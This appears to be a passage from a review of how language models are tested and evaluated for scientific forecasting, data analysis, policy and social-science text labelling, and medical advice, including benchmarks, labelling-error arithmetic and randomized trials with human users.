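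Open problems have been harder still. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues reported that GPT-based agents had tried several in theoretical physics and fully solved none, although similar agents had succeeded on open problems in mathematics.

### Forecasting experiments

A model that could reliably predict the results of experiments would save scientists a great deal of laboratory time. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 405 tasks built from physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. In each task, the model is given the setup and the measurements to be taken, and must predict the result. The researchers switched off web search so that models couldn't find the papers.

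The 15 models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%. Only some of the tasks are multiple-choice, and guessing randomly on those while getting all the others wrong would give an overall score of 10% to 13%. Background facts selected by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 points on average. When models wrote their own background notes, accuracy usually fell.

The experts were far better than the models at recognising which of their forecasts to trust. Before seeing the results, they rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. Their accuracy was about 5% on the tasks they rated least feasible and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% whatever feasibility rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no better a guide to it.

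An expert with 20% accuracy can therefore still be useful by forecasting only on tasks they consider feasible. But if accuracy is at least 5% at every rating and averages 20%, at most a fifth of the tasks can have 80% accuracy. The models were also more accurate on tasks that experts considered feasible, so a laboratory could ask an expert which of a model's forecasts to take seriously.

The newest models tested in *SciPredict*, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025. Later models may forecast better or judge their own forecasts better. Success at physics calculations would be weak evidence of either improvement, since the outcome of an experiment can depend on facts that nobody has measured yet.

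### Analysing data

Analysis of existing data falls between calculation and forecasting because the numbers are available, but the analyst has to decide what conclusions they can support. In *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish six capabilities. Descriptive analysis summarises the data, and exploratory analysis looks for patterns that might suggest a hypothesis. Inferential analysis tests whether a claim holds beyond the sample. Predictive analysis estimates unknown values, causal analysis estimates what an intervention would change, and mechanistic analysis explains the process that produced the data.

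The researchers base their main results on synthetic datasets with known equations, so they can calculate the right answers. Each question comes in an open version and a multiple-choice version. GPT-5.4 had the best overall score on the open questions.

| Capability | GPT-5.4, open questions | GPT-5.4, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 94.8% | 93.5% |
| Inferential | 67.3% | 78.5% |
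| Exploratory | 53.8% | 45.5% |
| Causal | 52.8% | 40.8% |
| Mechanistic | 47.0% | 83.0% |
| Predictive | 34.5% | 58.3% |

The overall score of 58% on open questions is a poor guide to any one of these. A scientist who found the model's summaries nearly always right and then asked it about causes would see nine times the error rate. Stronger models usually identified the relevant variables. Their mistakes were more often in choosing the analysis, modelling how variables relate and drawing a conclusion the evidence supports.

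The question format also affects which capabilities look weak. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4 seems good at explaining mechanisms and worst at causal questions. When it has to answer without options, which is closer to a scientist's work, it gets fewer than half the mechanistic questions right.

Even the open scores partly reflect familiarity with the test. Shi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, on other questions generated by the same process. Its score on the open questions rose from 5% to 53%, higher than any open-source model they tested without such training. The model may have learned some real data analysis, but few people would expect it to outperform those much larger models on a dataset from their own laboratory.

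Code that runs is weak evidence of a sound analysis. *Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) tested 2025 models on computational experiments and found that their programs mostly ran but often produced wrong results. The same was true of the statistical scripts that Perrett and colleagues collected.

### When a scientist is involved

In all these tests the model works alone, whereas a scientist would normally read its output and ask for changes. Chandra and colleagues believe that such feedback would substantially improve even the weakest agents in their study, but they did not test this. Some errors would be easy to correct. For example, two agents used the five-dimensional formulas in the four-dimensional black hole problem, which an expert would probably notice at once.

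Other errors would be hard to notice, especially when the agent's own checks appear to confirm the result. Opus 5.5 got the numbers wrong in 54% of its project runs. *FrontierPhysics* could detect this because the right values were already known, which isn't the case in new research. Suppose a physicist reviews 100 papers with the same error rate, accepts all 46 with correct numbers and catches three quarters of the other 54. About 13 or 14 wrong papers get through, so 23% of the accepted papers are wrong. If the physicist catches only half, the share is 37%. The tests don't show which figure is more realistic or how long the checking would take.

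These tests also provide little evidence of how well models choose what to study, because the topic is given. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, agents asked to suggest new problems focus on details that physicists find uninteresting, and are bad at switching to an easier but equally interesting question when they get stuck. The researchers acknowledge that they can't quantify this and that others may have had different experiences.

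Testing an agent without a scientist is still useful for deciding where one is needed. On this evidence, a physicist could delegate a well-posed calculation to the agent and check the answer, but would need to follow a whole project closely enough to question its assumptions. Measuring how much the agent helps would require comparing scientists working with and without it, as one randomized trial has done with novices in a biology laboratory.

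## Tests on policy analysis and social research

Policy analysts and social researchers often use language models to read text such as regulations, consultation responses, interviews and published studies. The models turn the text into labels, counts or summaries, which people then use to draw conclusions or make decisions. Most tests check only whether the labels and summaries are right. A few also check whether people would have reached the same conclusion by reading the text themselves, and the results of these tests are more worrying.

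### What policy benchmarks test

*POLIS-Bench* (Yang, Yao et al., 2025) tests models on about 3,000 questions that a language model wrote from Chinese and English policy documents on government websites. A third ask the model to find and explain a clause, a third ask for a solution to a concrete problem, and a third ask whether something complies with the rules. Another model grades the answers, and passes an answer if its core idea matches a reference answer, the reference supports its details and nothing is made up. DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of 11 models, at 77%.

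The researchers also used a standard numerical comparison of sentences to score how similar each answer was to the reference. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest similarity of all the models but the lowest accuracy (40%), apparently because it repeated clauses from the policy without answering the question.

Yang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 2,500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the remaining 558 rose from about 53% to 96%, while its score on GPQA Diamond stayed at 37%. So a science benchmark score can fail to reflect a large change in accuracy on policy questions. However, each policy text had about three questions, and the researchers divided the questions between training and testing at random. For about 97% of the test questions, the model had probably trained on another question about the same text. Its accuracy on a new law would therefore probably be lower than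 96%.

*PolicyLLM* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes *PolicyBench*, a set of about 21,000 questions on US and Chinese policy at three levels: memorisation, understanding and application. More than a third of the questions ask about details such as a policy's date or the content of an article. Only 256 (about 1%) ask for a decision in a realistic scenario.

The 11 models scored 42% to 62% on memorisation and 66% to 80% on application. Higher scores on application suit officials, who can give the model the document instead of relying on its memory. However, the two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because the application level includes open questions for which language models grade the answers and can give partial credit. Bao and colleagues also tested 12 university students, but they had no policy expertise, so the results don't show how models compare with professionals.

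Neither team reports checking whether models with higher scores do better policy work. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that real policy analysis involves more ambiguity and value judgements than their questions, which are mostly multiple-choice or true-or-false.

*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) used a task closer to real work. The researchers took 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious harm to children, and matched 493 official recommendations with the evidence behind them. GPT-4o then wrote its own recommendations from the same evidence. Five experts with experience of government policymaking rated each of 240 recommendations on a scale from 1 to 3. Average ratings were about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and 2.5 for agreement with the official recommendation.

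The experts judged that an agency could put about 60% of the model's recommendations into practice. Edwards and colleagues give no such figure for the official recommendations, which they say are often poor, so it is hard to know whether 60% is good.

They also compared the experts' ratings with six automatic measures, three of which used a language model as the grader. None of the measures had a correlation above 0.5 with the experts' ratings, and two of the three model graders favoured their own writing. These results are a reason for caution about *POLIS-Bench*, because Yang and colleagues have not yet calibrated their grader against expert judgement.

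### An official survey in six countries

The OECD and the European Commission run a survey of science and innovation policies called STIP Compass. For each policy, national experts write a short description, state the objectives, and choose codes for the policy instruments (such as tax relief), target groups and themes. *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses* (Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could do this from the web pages the experts had cited. The pilot covered 845 policies from Canada, Finland, Germany, Korea, Spain and Türkiye.

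The paper reports agreement on the codes for 84% to 95% of policies, counting any policy for which the model chose at least one of the expert's codes.

| Field | Codes chosen by experts | Codes chosen by GPT-4o | Policies with at least one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy instruments | 1,281 | 2,336 | 85% |
| Target groups | 3,828 | 4,727 | 95% |
| Policy themes | 1,895 | 3,013 | 84% |

When an expert and a model each choose several codes, they can easily match on at least one by chance. If an expert picks five of the 33 target groups and a model picks six at random, they will have at least one in common 66% of the time. The 95% is still well above this. For instruments and themes, where people choose only about two codes per policy, random choices would rarely match.

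The larger problem is that at least 45% of GPT-4o's instrument codes were ones the experts had not chosen. Some of these may be correct, because a busy respondent might list only the main instrument. But an analyst who used the model's codes to count how often governments use each instrument would get totals averaging almost twice the experts'.

Agreement was lower on the written answers. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, found full or high overlap between the two descriptions for about 75% of policies but only 42% of objectives. About 36% of objectives had no overlap. Cole and colleagues explain that the model tended to list the steps a programme would take, while people wrote about its purpose, which is a serious difference for a survey of policy objectives.

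The results also leave out many policies. Between 25% (Germany) and 47% (Türkiye) of policies had no web link or too little text for the model to use, and the researchers excluded others because the model could not identify a policy instrument. Cole and colleagues propose that models produce a first draft and experts correct it, which is reasonable given these figures. Some F1 scores in the paper reach 98%, but they measure how well other models could learn to reproduce GPT-4o's codes, so they would be just as high if GPT-4o made the same mistakes every time.

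### Themes in public opinion

Researchers can also use models to find themes in what people say about a policy issue. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a model to find what Americans think about the economic effects of AI, based on 5.5 million Reddit entries and 1,058 interviews that a chatbot conducted with US adults. For comparison, two researchers read six reports by organisations such as Gallup and the Pew Research Center and agreed on a list of 22 themes.

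The model's analysis found 16 of the 22 themes in the Reddit data, 16 in the interviews and 18 in the two combined. It also found 13 themes that were not in the reports, including universal basic income and the protection of labour rights.

These are good results for a first look at a topic, but they don't measure the model's accuracy. If a theme is missing, the model may have missed it, or people may never have mentioned it. The interviews missed the fairness of AI hiring tools, for example, but the chatbot had not asked about hiring. An extra theme could be a real concern that the reports overlooked or a grouping that the model invented. To separate these explanations, people would have to analyse the same posts and interviews without the model.

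Counts of themes are even less certain. About 26% of the relevant quotes from the interviews concerned the government's role, compared with 1.3% of those from Reddit. The interviewer had a section on that subject, so the difference is weak evidence of what the public cares about. An official who saw only one of these figures could easily misread it.

Liu and colleagues also gave an early version of the tool to 11 policy researchers. Seven rated its speed positively, and on average they found two more themes with it than with their usual methods in the same 10 to 15 minutes. They were least satisfied with the quality of the data, partly because they could not tell who had written the posts. They saw the tool as a way to start a project, before consulting experts or running a survey.

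### The UK government's consultation tool

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses. Its AI team built a tool called Consult to help analyse them. A model first proposes a list of themes for each question, which officials can edit. The model then labels each response with the themes it contains.

The first live test used a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as botox and fillers, which drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that six Scottish officials divided the responses between them, checked the tool's labels and changed any they thought were wrong. The researchers then treated the officials' labels as correct.

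They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the correct labels that the tool found with the share of the tool's labels that were correct. If an official assigns themes A, B and C to a response and the tool assigns only A and B, the F1 score for that response is 0.8, because the tool's labels are all correct but it found only two of the three. The average score was 0.76, and the officials left the tool's labels unchanged for 60% of responses.

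Human labellers also disagree with each other. In an earlier evaluation, two people who labelled the same responses chose identical themes 62% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.81 with each other. Makinson and colleagues conclude that the tool differs from a person about as much as two people differ.

This comparison probably makes the tool look better than it is, because the officials saw its labels before deciding. They spent a median of 23 seconds on each response, and at that speed they may have accepted labels they would not have chosen themselves. BBC News' *AI tool put to test sifting public views on botox and fillers* reported "nearly identical" results from humans set the same task, but the officials were checking labels, which is easier than assigning them from scratch. A fairer test would have officials label a sample without seeing the tool's answers. On the other hand, only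 one official reviewed each response, and some of the officials' changes were mistakes, which would make the tool look worse than it is.

According to the evaluation, the ranking of themes matters more for policy than exact counts, and the officials' changes barely affected the ranking. On most questions, themes moved about one place or less on average. The 16 themes on the third question moved an average of 1.25 places, compared with the 5.3 expected if they had been ranked at random. But one theme on that question and one on the first each moved five places.

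On the second question, which Makinson and colleagues use as an illustration, the officials' corrections reversed the order of the top two themes. The tool found theme A in 318 responses and theme B in 277. After the corrections, A had 250 and B had 329. The evaluation describes the top three as unchanged, which is true only if their order doesn't matter. A minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received a different answer from the tool's results than from the corrected ones.

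The errors were uneven across themes. The tool overcounted theme A by 27% and undercounted theme B by 16%. It was also bad at recognising responses that fit none of the listed themes. It used "Other" 47 times, while the officials used it 793 times, though the officials sometimes chose it because they had forgotten an existing theme. This weakness could matter a great deal in a consultation, where one purpose is to hear arguments that officials had not thought of.

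The UK Government says officials will always review the themes and how the tool sorts responses into them. The officials in the Scottish test said they would prefer not to check every response in future, but wanted some human checks before they would trust the results.

### When there is no correct answer

Makinson and colleagues point out that there is no objective truth about which themes a response contains. If two careful officials disagree about a response, a model that agrees with one will be wrong according to the other. Measured accuracy therefore depends on whose judgement the researchers chose as the standard, and the best achievable score is well below 100%.

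Policy proposals are even harder to grade. Yang and colleagues write that policy analysis involves weighing trade-offs and presenting competing views, yet their grader compares every answer with a single reference answer. Suppose a model is asked how a city should reduce traffic, and the reference answer proposes better buses. A model that makes a good case for road charges would probably fail. A test can't settle whether road charges are better than buses, because that depends partly on how much weight the city gives to cost, fairness and air quality.

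Researchers can still check parts of such an answer, including whether its figures are correct and whether it leaves out a major objection. They can also report how often experts agree with each other, as Makinson and colleagues did. Removing disputed cases makes scoring easier, but those cases may matter most to the decision.

### How labelling errors create false differences

A model's labels can also mislead when every text has a clear correct label. Suppose researchers use 1,000 comments from each of two regions to find out whether support for a policy differs between them, and true support is 30% in both. A model labels each comment as supportive or not. Its sensitivity is 90% in both regions, but its specificity is 95% in region A and only 85% in region B, where it mistakes more of the other comments for support, perhaps because people there use more sarcasm.

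| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters correctly counted | 270 of 300 | 270 of 300 |
| Others wrongly counted as supporters | 35 of 700 | 105 of 700 |
| Measured support | 30.5% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy | 93.5% | 86.5% |

The model's average accuracy is 90%, but differential error produces a gap of 7 percentage points where none exists. With 1,000 comments per region, a standard test would find the gap statistically significant, with a p-value of about 0.001. Collecting more comments would make the false result look more certain, because the test accounts for chance but not for mistakes in the labels.

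Differential error can also reverse a real difference. If true support in region B were 25%, measured support would be 33.75%, and region B would seem more supportive than region A when it is actually less supportive.

Errors are less harmful when they are equally common in both regions. If true support is π, then

measured support = (1 − specificity) + π × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

When sensitivity and specificity are the same in both regions, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1. If both are 90%, this factor is 0.8, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8. Researchers might miss a small gap because the model understates it, but the model's errors would not create a gap where none exists or reverse the direction of a real one.

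The same thing can happen over time. If a company updates its model between two rounds of a survey and specificity falls from 95% to 85%, support will seem to rise by 7 points even though nobody has changed their mind. Researchers could not detect the problem from overall accuracy in either case. They need error rates for each group or period, which they can estimate by checking a sample from each by hand.

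### Wrong conclusions from good labels

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this kind of problem changes a study's conclusion. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. Each text already had a label from people or another trusted source. They had 18 models relabel the texts, using several reasonable prompts for each task, which produced 13 million labels.

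They then tested 2,361 hypotheses. A typical one is that Conservative and Labour manifestos contain different shares of right-wing statements. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the original labels and another with the model's. The model's labels led to a wrong conclusion if they showed a significant difference where the original labels did not, missed one that the original labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction.

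GPT-4o's labels had the lowest rate of wrong conclusions, 31%. When the original labels showed no significant difference, GPT-4o's labels showed one 26% of the time. When the original labels did show a significant difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The overall rate gives equal weight to the two situations, (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31. The smallest models had a rate of about 50%, only slightly below the 53% for random labels.

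On one task, some models had a labelling F1 score of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. The example of the two regions shows how this can happen, since 90% accuracy was enough to create a 7-point gap, and many of the differences that social scientists study are no larger than that.

Benchmark scores had some predictive value. Models that scored above 50% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, led to wrong conclusions about 30% of the time on average, compared with close to 50% for models that scored below 20%. This is a rare direct check of a general benchmark against research results. It supports using such scores to rule out weak models, but a 30% error rate is far too high for most research, so a high score isn't enough reason to rely on a model.

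A dishonest researcher could also choose the model and prompt that give the desired result. For 94% of the hypotheses with no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. With only the seven best models, this was still possible for 70%. A researcher who tried several prompts and reported only the one that "worked" could produce a misleading result without noticing, so Baumann and colleagues recommend registering the model and prompt in advance.

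The 31% figure needs careful interpretation because the original labels come from a limited number of texts and may themselves give the wrong result. If the original labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the study counts this as a wrong conclusion, although the evidence has barely changed. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where a second team of human coders would also change some results. But errors remained substantial far from the threshold, so borderline cases don't explain all of them.

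About half of the hypotheses also came from splitting texts by a keyword, which may not resemble what a social scientist would test. The models are now old, and the researchers limited each answer to 20 tokens, or roughly 15 words, which left no room for reasoning. Current models that reason before answering may do considerably better. However, the researchers also made the test easier by removing texts on which human coders had disagreed.

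Many social scientists have been less cautious. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using models to label text and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions. Of those 85, 48 did not address validating the model. Many papers in the field report that models label text as well as people or better, but this can be true even when the conclusions drawn from those labels are wrong. Using only 100 human labels, with none from a model, gave false positives about 10% of the time, though such a small sample will miss many real differences.

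### Summaries that claim too much

Policymakers often read a study's summary instead of the study itself. A summary can get every number right and still apply the result too widely. For example, a trial might find that a drug reduced pain in 200 women over 60, while the summary says only that the drug reduces pain.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

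People overgeneralise too, but less often. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high for model summaries as for human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The ratio of frequencies is smaller than the ratio of odds. If 20% of human summaries contained a broad generalisation, the odds would be 0.25 for human summaries and 1.21 for model summaries. About 55% of model summaries would then contain one, which is less than three times the human share.

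A follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), suggests a possible cause. Generics are statements, such as "exercise improves memory", that leave out whom they apply to and how often. Models rated scientific conclusions and generics more highly than both laypeople and scientists did. Models that rate broad claims as more credible than experts do may also be more likely to write them. The paper doesn't establish this link, and it notes that a model's high rating of a claim may sometimes be justified. DeepSeek-V3.1 often defended its ratings by pointing to related findings or a scientific consensus.

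Overgeneralisation is a particular risk for policy because governments often need to know whether a result applies to their own population. If a job-training programme worked for recent graduates in one city, a summary that leaves out "recent graduates" could lead a ministry to offer the programme to older unemployed people nationwide. An accuracy test that checks the facts stated in the summary might not detect the omission.

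### Errors in systematic reviews

A systematic review tries to find all the studies on a question and often combines their results into a single estimate. A model can screen abstracts, copy data from the papers or write the summary. Mistakes at each stage affect the estimate differently.

Missing some studies may change a review's average result only slightly. Suppose 40 trials are relevant, and half found an effect of 0.4 standard deviations while half found none, so the average is 0.2. A model that screens with 90% sensitivity misses four trials. Even if all four found no effect, the average of the remaining 36 rises only to 0.22. But in a safety review, the same sensitivity could be dangerous if one of the missed trials is the only one to report a rare side effect.

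Studies that find no effect are less likely to appear in journals, so the published studies may already be a biased selection, and perfect screening would not fix that. Experts who combine studies learn to adjust for this bias, but *Generics in science communication* warns that models may not.

A copying error can distort a review's result more than a missed study. Suppose a review combines ten trials with 100 patients in each group. In every trial, the treated patients score 2 points higher and the standard deviation is 10, so the standardized effect is 2 / 10 = 0.2. The standard error of each group's average is 10 / √100 = 1. If the model records this standard error as the standard deviation for both groups in one trial, that trial's effect becomes 2 / 1 = 2.0. If all the trials count equally, the combined estimate rises from 0.2 to 0.38.

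Each trial has six numbers: an average, a standard deviation and a group size for each of the two groups. The model has therefore copied 58 of 60 numbers correctly, an accuracy of 97%, but its two errors nearly doubled the apparent benefit of the treatment. An experienced reviewer would probably question an effect of 2.0. If the model had instead copied the results for a subgroup of patients, the effect might look plausible, and a reviewer would have to go back to the paper to find the mistake.

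## Randomized trials with people using the models

A test of the model alone can't measure how often a reviewer goes back to the paper, because that depends on the reviewer. Most medical benchmarks also test the model without a user. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 39 of them and found that leading models scored 84% to 90% on exam-style tests but only 45% to 69% on tests that imitate practice. Those ranges come from different tests with different scoring, and no patient or doctor acts on the answers in either kind. To find out what happens when people act on a model's answers, researchers have run trials with members of the public, clinicians, laboratory novices and social scientists.

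### What randomization adds

Suppose half the doctors in a hospital are careful and make errors in 10% of visits, while the other half make errors in 20%. If all the careful doctors adopt a new tool and nobody else does, the tool's users will make errors half as often as their colleagues even if the tool does nothing. If researchers assign the tool at random, each group will contain about the same share of careful doctors, and a useless tool will show no effect beyond chance. Random assignment also tends to balance differences that nobody measured.

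Unlike a benchmark, a trial also has a control group, so it can measure whether people get better results with the model than without it. They may do no better, or even worse, however high the model scores. For example, a chatbot that gives good advice 80% of the time doesn't help people who would have found the same advice with a search engine.

A randomized trial can still be too small to give a precise estimate, or use a poor outcome measure. Randomizing doctors instead of patients also makes the estimate less precise, because one doctor's patients tend to have similar outcomes. A trial that randomizes 100 doctors with 9,000 patients in total therefore provides less information than one that randomizes the 9,000 patients individually, and its groups can end up uneven by chance.

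### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined they were the patient and chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice.

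Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right response to each. Four other doctors, who hadn't seen those answers, listed the conditions they considered relevant. A participant's answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from the combined list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

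Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the model users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If the model users were right a third of the time, for example, the control group would be right about 47% of the time.

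The models did much worse at choosing the right response. On their own, they were correct 56.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People using them chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

### Where the information was lost

Users did not always give the models the information they needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, averaged across the three, compared with 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message left out necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

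Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, the user gave a correct answer at most about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

The models also contributed to the confusion. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The models correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Some users narrowed the conversation themselves by asking, for example, whether stress could be the cause. One user explained their choice by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident", but a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is right.

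Part of the gap between 95% and 34.5% may come from the scoring. An answer needed only one matching condition to count as correct, so a model that listed many conditions had more chances to be right than a participant who named one. This can't explain why the control group did better than the model users, since both groups answered the same questions under the same rule.

### Whether tests predicted the results

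Bean and colleagues compared two cheaper kinds of test with the trial. The first was a set of 236 MedQA questions on the conditions in the ten scenarios. The models generally scored above the human pass mark of 60%, but their scores on a topic were largely uncorrelated with how well their users did on the matching scenario. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

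Some topics had very few questions, such as tinnitus with six and brain haemorrhage with ten. A score on six questions can have a standard error of 20 percentage points, which would hide a moderate correlation. The difference in level is still clear, because the models' MedQA scores were higher than their users' success rates in naming conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario.

The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients, a popular way to make benchmarks more realistic. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did. On scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher at choosing a response, real people scored only about 2 to 3 points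 higher. The two groups' scores for naming conditions were unrelated.

The trial is also a small test of whether the model that performs best on its own is the best one for people to use. The last column below shows the average number of relevant conditions in a participant's answer, with its 95% confidence interval.

| Group | Model alone | Mentioned in conversation | Relevant conditions per answer |
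|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 0.39 to 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 0.42 to 0.54 |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Control | – | – | 0.55 to 0.67 |

The ranking of the models changes from column to column. The differences between models in the conversations are small enough to be due to chance, and three models are too few to show whether rankings generally carry over. Still, choosing Llama 3 over GPT-4o for its 99.2% score would have brought no measurable benefit.

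### Old models and untrained users

Developers have long since replaced all three models, and the participants had no training in using them, so the results may not apply to newer models or trained users. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but doubt that higher scores would necessarily help real users.

Better medical knowledge could have done very little to help users name conditions. If everything else had stayed the same, raising the models' own accuracy from 95% to 100% would have raised their users' accuracy from at most 34.5% to about 36%. If users had instead kept 80% of the relevant suggestions they saw, their accuracy would have been about 55%, well above the control group's. A newer model could achieve some of this gain by asking better questions and giving one clear recommendation, but only a test with users can show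 whether it does. The models had more to gain from better judgement in choosing the right response, which they got wrong almost half the time on their own.

Researchers have run similar tests on newer models, but without users. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) responded in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* to a report that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. That report used an exam-style format with four fixed options and no clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave 17 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in that format and as messages like those a patient might write. They blame the format for the failures, so an exam can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. But researchers wrote the messages, and a real patient might leave out an important symptom.

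Trials of newer systems with people are starting to appear, but they don't yet settle the objection. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) ran in the United States from November 2025 to May 2026 and compared a plain chatbot with a structured assistant that helps patients prepare for an appointment. Everyone in it used a language model, so it can't show whether either tool is better than none. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* is closer to the British trial. It compares people using a chatbot for self-diagnosis with people using an ordinary internet search, and the trial registry lists it as completed.

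The best evidence that the user matters is *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), in which 68 medical students diagnosed cases with or without a language model. Those with the model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

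Medical students know which findings to report and can judge whether a suggested disease fits those findings. The students' cases also left more room for a model to improve on what participants could do without it. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions that many people could identify with a search engine, and they note that results might differ for rare ones. The two trials differ in both users and diseases, so comparing them can't show how much each contributed to the difference in results.

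### From written cases to patients in Kenya

Researchers have studied the medical use of language models in Kenya at three stages. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared written advice from models and doctors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the records of about 40,000 visits to clinicians who had a model and clinicians who did not. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) followed patients for 14 days.

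| Study | Models | Outcome | With a model | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mwaniki and colleagues | GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, MedGemma | Rated expert knowledge, out of 5 | 4.25 to 4.73 (models alone) | 2.76 |
| Korom and colleagues | GPT-4o | Rated treatment errors | 13% fewer | – |
| Agweyu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% |

The advantage gets smaller and less certain as the outcome gets closer to the patient's health. But this comparison doesn't cleanly test whether the written cases predicted the later results, because Mwaniki and colleagues didn't include GPT-4o and collected the models' answers in July and August 2025, after the patient trial had finished enrolling.

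Their comparison also favoured the models. Kenyan nurses wrote the 507 cases, and 51 doctors, most with less than a year of experience, wrote replies by hand as if advising a nurse. The models were instructed to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. The doctors' replies had a median length of 100 words, while the models' medians ranged from 377 to 1,015. One of the biggest differences in the ratings was for omitting critical information, which is easier to avoid in a longer reply. The six physicians who rated the replies weren't told who had written them, but could often have guessed from the length. Mwaniki and colleagues warn against reading the scores as evidence of better care.

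### Fewer errors in the records

Korom and colleagues studied AI Consult, a tool built into the medical records system of Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Whenever a clinician finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, GPT-4o checks it in the background. A green mark means it found no problem, and a yellow mark means the clinician may want to read a comment. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can then ignore it. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree.

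Penda randomly gave the tool to about half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, so 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. Outside physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, from March to April 2025, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

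The paper also reports that the tool prevented one treatment error for every 13.9 visits, or 7.2 per 100. If this was a 12.7% reduction, the raters must have found treatment errors in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. These rates are very high, and the raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on treatment errors was 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

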